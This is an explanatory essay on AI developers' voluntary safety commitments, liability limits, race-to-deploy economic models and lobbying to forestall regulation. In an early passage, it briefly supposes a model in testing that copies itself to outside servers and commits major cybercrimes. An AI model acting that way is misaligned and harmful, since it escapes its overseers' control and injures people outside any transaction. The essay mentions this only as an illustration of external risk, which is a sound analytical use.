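# Corporate self-regulation and lobbying over the risks of AI development

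## What is self-regulation, and why is it hard when others bear the risk?

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry sets for itself, without legal penalties for breaking them. In artificial intelligence (AI), it consists of safety policies, industry standards and promises to governments. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the time. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

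AI companies profit from building powerful systems, but much of the harm those systems might do would fall on people who don't share in the profit. A possible harm to people other than the company that creates it and its customers is called an external risk, or in economics an externality. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts a customer who comes to minor harm by following a model's faulty advice with a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. The definition leaves out customers because they can take their business elsewhere if they get bad advice, which gives the company a commercial reason to do better. The victims of the cybercrimes can't put that pressure on the company because they never bought anything from it.

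### A launch that pays the company

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend another month testing it. Releasing now earns an extra $1 billion but adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. These figures are invented, but their scale is not absurd. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a figure of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina.

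The early launch has an expected cost to society of 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, while the company gains $1 billion. The company ought to wait unless a month's earlier access is worth more than $9 billion to customers and everyone else.

The company is worth $500 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, even if a court would make it pay for all the damage it caused. Its own expected cost is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the $1 billion it gains, so it launches. The other $9.5 billion of expected harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

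This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless and everyone there accepts the figures above. A worse potential accident wouldn't change the decision either, because the company's expected cost would still be $0.5 billion if the harm were $100 trillion. With these numbers, only a company worth more than $1 trillion would choose to wait.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full sum for which a court holds it liable. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability.

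In the model behind the example, x is the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, so the company should add care until the last dollar spent on it reduces expected loss by just one dollar. But a company with assets A, smaller than L, pays at most A. If it is liable for any harm it causes and cares only about its average result, it minimises x + p(x)A instead and takes too little care. In the launch example, A is a twentieth of L, so the company counts only five cents of every dollar of expected harm. Shavell shows that a company takes no care at all when its assets are small enough relative to the harm.

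When others bear the risk, a company may do too much of a risky activity and take too little care in doing it. An electric utility with $100 million in assets, for example, may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay those billions. It may then run the plant with too little care. The AI developer faces both choices. Suppose a $0.7 billion safeguard would remove the added risk. Society would benefit if the company bought the safeguard and launched, but the company would skip it because the safeguard would save it only $0.5 billion in expected losses.

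Shavell found that the shortfall in care is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. That result assumes that courts know what proper care is, which is doubtful for a technology this new. A careful company would also still pay nothing for the harm that remained. Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem either, because a person with $30,000 who insured against the full $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on others.

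There is good evidence that real companies behave this way. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied Texas oil and gas drillers before and after an insurance requirement made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. The theory predicts that the rule would change the behavior of small drillers, who had little to lose, but not of large ones, and this is what happened. Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect in 2001, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful shift, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market.

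Whether frontier developers resemble the small drillers depends on the size of the accident. Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. Trout concluded, reversing his earlier view, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but it cannot be right for a $10 trillion one, because no company has that much money. And nobody could bring a lawsuit over human extinction, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out.

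Trout's other, more fundamental objection is that the standard model counts only the money a company has today, and leaves out both its future profits and everything its leaders value besides money. Leaving out future profits has little effect on the launch example, since a company's market value already includes the profits that investors expect. But leaving out what else leaders value could matter a great deal. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover an accident, and puts more weight on founders' overconfidence and on competition for market share, which pushes every developer to hurry.

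But motives other than money can also favour caution, and the best case for self-regulation rests on them. Executives and their families would be exposed to any catastrophe they caused. Some take the prospect seriously. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who believes that has a personal reason to be careful, but their own possible loss is only a tiny fraction of the total for everyone exposed to the risk.

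### Policies, codes and pledges

A company can regulate itself by writing its own policy. Among AI developers, this policy is usually a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the company says it will apply. Several companies can also agree on an industry code, often through an association such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023. Companies can also negotiate a pledge with a government, as several did with the White House in July 2023. Six companies signed another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026.

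| Form | Who writes the rules | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Criticism and lost trust |
| Industry code | A group of companies | Criticism; at most, expulsion from the group |
| Negotiated pledge | Companies and a government | Criticism, and perhaps a new law |
| Co-regulation | Industry and the state | State intervention |
| Law | The state | Legal penalties |

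The first three rows of the table are forms of self-regulation. The promises in them are voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that the law does not require. Some schemes don't fit the table well. For example, a government agency can write a standard itself and let companies choose whether to adopt it, as the US standards agency NIST did with its AI Risk Management Framework.

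Reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies hold a company to its voluntary commitments, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models while they run. The paper found self-regulation the weakest of the four. Three of the verification methods it considers cannot work under self-regulation alone, because each needs a trusted outsider to vouch for the result. Self-regulation did better than the alternatives only at keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

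Self-regulation in older industries had the same weakness. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) drew on an inventory of 88 collective environmental commitments around the world, half of them from the chemical industry. The typical commitment set qualitative goals and did not provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

In co-regulation, companies help to write the rules and the state enforces them, which combines the industry's knowledge with the state's power. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on audiovisual media, distinguishes this from self-regulation, in which companies and other groups adopt guidelines for themselves and do their own monitoring and enforcing. Co-regulation adds a legal link to the legislature, and the state can step in if the scheme misses its objectives. The directive supports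 both methods because measures work better with the active support of the companies concerned. It also identifies the prospect of legislation as an important reason such codes succeed, and does not accept self-regulation as a substitute for the legislature's own duties. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) was stricter, excluding both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake.

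Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to co-regulation. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including AI companies. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the AI Act, the law behind it, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models from August 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that regulators will generally treat adherence to the code as proof of compliance, while a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way.

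### Disclosure and political influence

Besides pledges, companies manage external risk through disclosure and political influence. Disclosure is what they tell the public and officials about the dangers of their models and their own failures. Political influence includes spending on elections and lobbying, which means trying directly to sway legislators or officials.

A company's pledge means little to outsiders who cannot see whether the company keeps it, and the company holds most of the information needed to check. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI developers draft their own voluntary commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and their own reports are the only check.

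A company can promise restraint in public and oppose a binding version of it in private. The promise may even make that opposition more effective, by persuading legislators that they don't need to act. Companies have long adopted voluntary measures to reduce the demand for a law, a practice known as forestalling regulation. Börkey and Lévêque judged that industries had designed most of their collective environmental commitments with lobbying in mind, to show officials and the public improvements that were profitable anyway. Japan's main business federation launched a voluntary climate plan in 1997. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a review of case studies, reports that industry embraced the plan partly to avoid mandatory requirements.

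A company can oppose a bill without being hypocritical if it willingly follows a rule but thinks the bill would apply that rule badly or to the wrong companies. Judging whether its opposition is hypocritical requires comparing what the company promised with what it asked legislators to do.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

A company can keep a pledge without changing what it does. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 it had already met most of its commitments. But a case study in Resources found that the cement industry's fuel efficiency had improved each year at about the same rate as over the previous two decades, so the industry had promised only to continue what it was already doing.

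So the test for self-regulation is whether a company acted differently than it would have anyway. Economists call what it would have done the counterfactual. Researchers can estimate this from a long record from before the promise, as in the cement study, or from similar companies that promised nothing. Climate Wise, a US programme in which companies chose their own steps to cut emissions, looked ineffective when compared with non-members. Members used about as much fuel as equivalent non-members, and the small differences in their energy use had vanished after two years.

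Existing laws can make it hard to tell whether a voluntary programme worked. Companies in another US programme, 33/50, cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by well over the 50 percent goal, and several studies credited the programme. A later study excluded two chemicals that an international treaty already restricted, and found that joining the programme was associated with higher emissions.

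Some voluntary pledges do work. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites an estimate that between 25 and 50 percent of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing came from voluntary agreements and the policies that supported them. Across the energy programmes that Resources reviewed, the typical effect was a useful but modest cut of around 5 percent.

Self-regulation is harder to study in AI than in cement because there are only a handful of frontier developers, most have made similar promises, and the technology changes too fast for a twenty-year baseline. Researchers can look for cases where a company gave something up when neither its customers nor the law required it to. Testing a model for embarrassing errors before release is weak evidence of self-regulation, because customers want that anyway. In the launch example, waiting the month and giving up the $1 billion would be strong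 evidence. The comparison also has to include any stricter law that the pledge helped to hold off, because a company can keep its promise fully and still leave the public less protected than that law would have.

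## Why does competition push AI developers to take more risk?

The company in the launch example took the risk even though it had no rival. A rival gives a company another reason to hurry, because customers may go to whichever company releases first. A rival also makes caution less useful, because a careful company can give up its lead and the other company may still cause the accident.

Economists and AI researchers have modelled this problem in several ways, comparing racing (developing as fast as possible) with pacing (slowing down so that safety work can keep up).

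### Cutting safety to arrive first

The formal argument starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

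A team that gives up a little safety improves its odds of winning but makes its victory more likely to end badly. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, the two effects balance at a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and μ is how widely skill varies. The term e is how much each team minds losing to another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as it minds a disaster. If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 1/5, which raises it to 80 percent. Two teams that minded losing half as much would take no risk at all.

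*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

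The model also has a critical number of firms, above which reaching AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss for the firm that reaches it. Firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

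Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI first without a catastrophe is worth $10 billion to a firm, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $30 billion, and that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one whoever builds it. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −$2 billion, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival will certainly build AGI when the firm doesn't, losing has an expected value of −0.3 × 30, or −$9 billion. The firm therefore races, because winning leaves it $7 billion better off than losing.

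This would explain how executives can warn of disaster while spending billions to speed up the AI development that could cause it. Such a firm would also gain from a rule that limits every competitor equally. Bueno de Mesquita therefore told UChicago Harris that a company calling for industry-wide rules is not necessarily acting out of public spirit.

### When can rivals both slow down?

Unlike real companies, the firms in these models can't watch each other and adjust over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to full speed, and asked when self-interest alone would lead them to pace themselves.

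The model has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. This threshold rises at a fixed speed g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is 0.6, safety keeps up with firms that develop at 60 percent of full speed. The risk depends only on the more advanced of the two firms, so a firm that holds back gets no protection if its rival presses ahead. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

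A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance at full speed.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both race, their profits grow at α − β but they run the risk of disaster. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β) but no disaster can happen. Joint pacing therefore pays more than joint racing when the hazard is at least as large as the growth given up:

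hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10 a year, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.10, or 4 percent a year.

The 4 percent figure compares what the firms earn if they move together, but each firm chooses alone, so they may still race above it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own. Below 4 percent, pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that races forever does better whatever its rival does. From 4 percent up, pacing can be an equilibrium, but racing can also be one until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

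That upper limit is higher because a firm whose rival races regardless will suffer the damage β anyway. If the firm slows down, it loses growth at the full rate α and gets nothing back from the rival. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, the limit is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing only |
| 4% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
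| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The theoretical case for voluntary commitments is strongest in the middle range. At a hazard of 6 percent, if firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year, pacing is worth a third more to each firm than racing. But neither firm can secure that gain just by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds. A believable promise could move both firms from racing to pacing, as long as each expects that breaking the promise would make the other start racing.

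Faster safety research makes pacing viable in more cases. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the two limits fall by half, to 2 and 5 percent. But pacing can also come too late. A leading firm that is already far above the threshold prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime.

Pacing is even harder when firms can hide what they have built. AI companies have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead throughout the delay. Once its rival notices, it can only match that speed, so the lead is permanent. With g = 0.6, a one-year delay gives the firm that switched a lead equal to 0.4 years of full-speed work.

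In the example above, pacing lasts at a hazard of 4.5 percent only if the delay is shorter than about 17 months. At 6 percent, it lasts even with delays of almost six years, because a race would be much worse for both. Independent evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the delay and make cheating less attractive.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, letting two teams see each other's skill raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent when μ and e are both 1, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The conclusions differ because their teams choose only once and can use information only to compete, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to catch cheating. Frontier developers seem closer to the second case, since they release models repeatedly.

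### How strong is the pull of the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in a hypothetical scenario rather than measuring real companies. Three AI labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake.

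Delay makes the takeoff safer because safety knowledge builds up with time. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

Gan defines the hurdle as the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so none falls behind by waiting. The hurdle is then only the cost of receiving profits later, which the model sets at r = 0.25 percent a month.

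For a lab that is racing alone, a month of delay costs the same 0.25 percent plus some of its chance at the prize. The second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs. Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 a month and π = 0.5, it comes to 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But one lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. The hurdle is therefore three times as high:

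Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

That is about 8.3 percent a month, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule. A one-month delay that cut the hazard by 5 percentage points would clearly be worthwhile for the three labs together, but each lab acting alone would reject it.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
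| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore cannot show that real labs race because of a prize, because Gan assumed how hard they race and calculated how strong the prize would have to be.

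Gan also ran a lower-risk case, in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that chance to 3.8 percent. The hurdle under racing is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Even 25 percent is high compared with the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, which run from 5 to 10 percent. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, labs in the model race even without a prize, because each lab's impatience and neglect of the danger to others are enough to make it spend more than half its compute on research.

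The 69-month figure deserves particular caution. Under that rule, the labs almost entirely stop capability research for nearly six years while their compute doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold. It's hard to see who would pay for that many chips with progress so slow. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is more believable, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

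The model also separates the effect of rivalry from that of external risk. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each lab still counted only its share of the danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the prize still depended on speed, but each lab counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent. Making companies bear the harm they cause would therefore greatly reduce the risk without ending the race. The common rule in the model accounts only for the labs' joint profits, so a rule that also counted the public's losses could be stricter.

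The research is less settled on whether additional competitors increase the risk. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found the reverse. In that model, the most reckless competitor sets the danger for everyone. A more careful competitor falls behind without making itself safer, so it relaxes its limits until it matches the others. Two competitors are then the worst case, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn agrees, however, that a single developer would be safer than several rivals. The models give stronger support for a rule common to all developers than for merging five companies into two.

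### One company slowing alone

A company that believes it is racing too fast can slow down on its own, but in Gan's model of three labs, doing so nearly eliminates its chance of winning. If one lab slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. By the model's formulas, the rivals would finish in about 20 months and the restrained lab in 69, and the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent.

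An 18-percentage-point drop in the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but to achieve it a company would have to give up nearly all hope of leading. Anthropic and others have used this argument to explain why they don't slow down alone.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that if one company can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's example, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they slow down. But if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

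The labs in Gan's model also choose one level of research and stick to it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and in the middle range of hazards a leader's slowdown can begin a lasting period of pacing. One company's restraint therefore achieves little if its rivals intend to race regardless. It could achieve much more if the company offered to keep pacing as long as its rivals did, and if each company could see whether the others were still pacing.

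The White House Accord commits six companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from arriving early and the hurdle would stay at 8.3 percent a month.

The Accord could still make the race safer if it led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, which the Accord doesn't require, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. That drop was slightly larger than when one lab nearly stopped, but the labs offset part of the benefit by increasing capability research to 75 percent of compute. Adding a common rule on speed lowered the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent. Gan did not model how well the Accord's audits would work, so the analysis gives reason to doubt that the Accord will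 slow anyone down but doesn't show that it is useless.

In this model, a common rule would end the race, and so would every lab publishing its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so each would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies disclose far less, publishing late and keeping some research private. Publishing would also give their findings to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

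### What people did in a race game

These models rest on calculated incentives, which people may not follow. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play competing technology companies. Their main regressions cover 338 participants.

Participants played in pairs, and in each round both chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it also paid more in every round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

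A winner who had made unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The game's rules strongly rewarded getting slightly ahead. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could beat a rival who always played safe by making one unsafe choice, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. But choosing unsafe every round against the same rival would carry a 90 percent chance of losing everything and earn about 12 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe and sharing the prize.

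The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, also did not predict unsafe play as expected. A group added later, with a 10 percent maximum, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time.

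The researchers then looked for other patterns and reported that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival had made one, and when they were falling behind. The evidence for the first pattern is fairly good. In a regression that included both players' previous choices and positions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In that same regression, players who were behind were no more likely to choose the unsafe option and, if anything, were slightly less likely to. The expected link appeared in a more complicated regression, and only for pairs who had both just played safe. It was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices.

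The experiment also can't show that competition makes people take more risk, because it had no comparison group who developed the technology without a rival. It didn't involve risk to others either, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It does suggest that people copy a competitor's risk-taking, and that raising the risk to themselves, at least from 60 to 90 percent, may do little to stop them. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to company boards, since the participants were competing for a £2 prize.

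### Do real companies face this race?

One objection is that AI companies don't compete for a single prize, since several can sell models at the same time and customers can switch when a better one appears. The danger in Gan's model does depend heavily on how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, racing labs would spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75 percent.

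But firms can race even without a single prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits continuously and neither ever wins outright, yet they still race when the hazard is low. They only need to expect that getting ahead will earn them more money and that a rival's progress will lose them money. Most technology markets meet these conditions, so the lack of a single prize probably weakens the race but doesn't remove the reason for it.

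The danger itself might also hold companies back. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description, arguing that people may overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses simple algebra to compare building with pausing when a rival pauses. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from a catastrophe, and p the chance that building the technology causes one. Building is then worth (1 − p)W − pD and pausing is worth zero, so pausing is better whenever p is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is better at any chance above 10 percent. Above that threshold, the race is a stag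 hunt, in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. A catastrophe would hit every competitor, so a company would suffer the same harm whether it deployed first or second. The size of the danger therefore has no effect on when it deploys. This reasoning holds if someone is going to deploy in any case, whereas the stag hunt holds if everyone could really stop. The two sides disagree mainly about what a company should expect its rivals to do. In the middle range of hazards, that expectation also determines whether the company chooses racing or pacing.

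A weakness of the stag hunt model is that its result depends on whose losses are included in D, the loss from a catastrophe. A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If winning would double its value, W, the gain from winning, equals D, and the company would pause only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent only if the company's leaders also count losses beyond its own. Several of them say that they do, but shared danger restrains a company only to the extent that its leaders actually count those losses.

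Fear of catastrophe can stop the race only if every competitor feels it strongly enough, since one exception can restart it. Polborn found that competitors can be extremely reckless even if they all fear catastrophe much more than they value winning, if a small technical advantage is likely to decide the contest. Fear can also weaken over time. Polborn recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to lose to the Nazis than to risk igniting the atmosphere. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the calculated chance was below about three in a million.

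Customers could also change developers' incentives if they preferred safer products. Gan's model leaves out what customers pay during the takeoff period, so it doesn't count the revenue a developer could earn by slowing down and using the freed research compute to serve paying users. In the pacing example, customers who cared less about having the most capable model would reduce α. If α fell from 0.25 to 0.20 while β stayed the same, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2 percent a year instead of 4, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 8 percent instead of 10.

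However, customers mostly reward the kinds of safety that protect them. Their demand can therefore make products better while leaving much of the risk to others unchanged, unless the same precautions protect both groups.

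## Why would a company limit itself before the law requires it?

Competition pushes AI developers to hurry, yet the leading ones have all adopted some limits that no law required at the time. Companies in older industries did the same. A company's motives affect which precautions it takes and when it abandons them. For example, a company that only wants to hold off a law has little reason to keep its precautions once the bill fails.

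Some precautions save money. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the theory that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, so cutting emissions also cuts a factory's costs. It is harder to explain why a company would accept a limit that costs it money.

### Holding off a law

Companies can forestall regulation because winning a law is hard for citizens, who have to learn about the problem, find allies and persuade legislators. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that take advantage of this by voluntarily making enough of the changes citizens want that the rest aren't worth a campaign.

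Suppose a law would cost a company 10 and benefit citizens by 12, and citizens would have to spend 4 to win it. If the company does nothing, citizens organise, because they would gain 8 overall. If the company instead spends 4 on measures worth 9 to citizens, the law would add only 3. That is less than the 4 they would have to spend to win it, so they don't organise.

| What happens | Company | Citizens |
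|---|---|---|
| Citizens organise and win the law | −10 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| The company acts and no law follows | −4 | 9 |
| The company promises to act, then drops the measures before spending anything | 0 | 0 |

Both sides do better when the company acts than when citizens win the law. For citizens, this follows from the model. Let B be the benefit of the law, c the cost of organising and v the value of the voluntary measures. Citizens will decide not to organise only if B − v is no more than c, so v must be at least B − c. This is also what they would gain by campaigning for the law and winning. Measures that deter well-informed citizens from organising therefore leave them at least as well off as a successful campaign would. In the example, the measures have to be worth at least 8.

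That is a strong argument for self-regulation, but it assumes citizens can judge the measures correctly. If the measures were worth 2 but appeared to be worth 9, citizens would still stay at home and end up with 2 instead of 8.

Citizens also get very little under this argument when organising is expensive. If a law worth 12 to them cost 11 to win, the company could satisfy them with measures worth 1. If it cost more than 12, the company would not need to do anything. Companies with this motive should therefore do more where their opponents are stronger. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this: companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is imperfect because a place with many conservationists probably also has many customers and employees who dislike pollution.

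For AI, this part of the model is discouraging. The people exposed to a catastrophe live all over the world, and each has little reason to pay for a campaign that would protect everyone else too.

### What happens when the pressure passes?

Once citizens stop campaigning, the company could save 4 by withdrawing the measures. If citizens can mount another campaign for 4, they would again gain 8 from the law, and that threat keeps the company from withdrawing. But a second campaign can become more expensive as allies leave and legislators turn to other subjects. If it would cost 13, the company can safely drop the measures, and citizens get nothing.

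Citizens who foresee this should be harder to satisfy. Suppose they have only one chance to win the law. Standing down is then worth 9 times the probability that the company keeps its measures, while fighting is worth 8. They should stand down only if that probability is at least 8/9, or about 89 percent.

A company that can't offer that much assurance loses too, because it faces the law and pays 10. It therefore has a selfish reason to make its measures hard to reverse. A chemical company can do this by installing equipment, since it has little to gain from removing a filter it has already paid for. An AI developer can easily rewrite a safety policy, so its promise needs further support, such as a binding contract or a law.

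*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and regulators interact over time when activists can organise boycotts. Without an active regulator, companies limit themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies limit themselves to forestall public rules, while activists use boycotts to make those rules more likely. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay is a particular problem in AI, where a rule that arrives two years late may apply to systems nobody uses any more.

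Governments sometimes knowingly accept weak promises from companies. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that reach environmental goals. Officials may use this weak tool because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case, the agreement doesn't hold off a stronger measure, because none was available. *Fugazi regulation for AI* (2024) suggests that officials may also choose to tolerate ethics washing, or making a show of ethics without changing much, early in a technology's life, when they are optimistic about it and unsure how it will develop.

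### Do voluntary measures weaken support for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes experiments on how learning about voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for government rules among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

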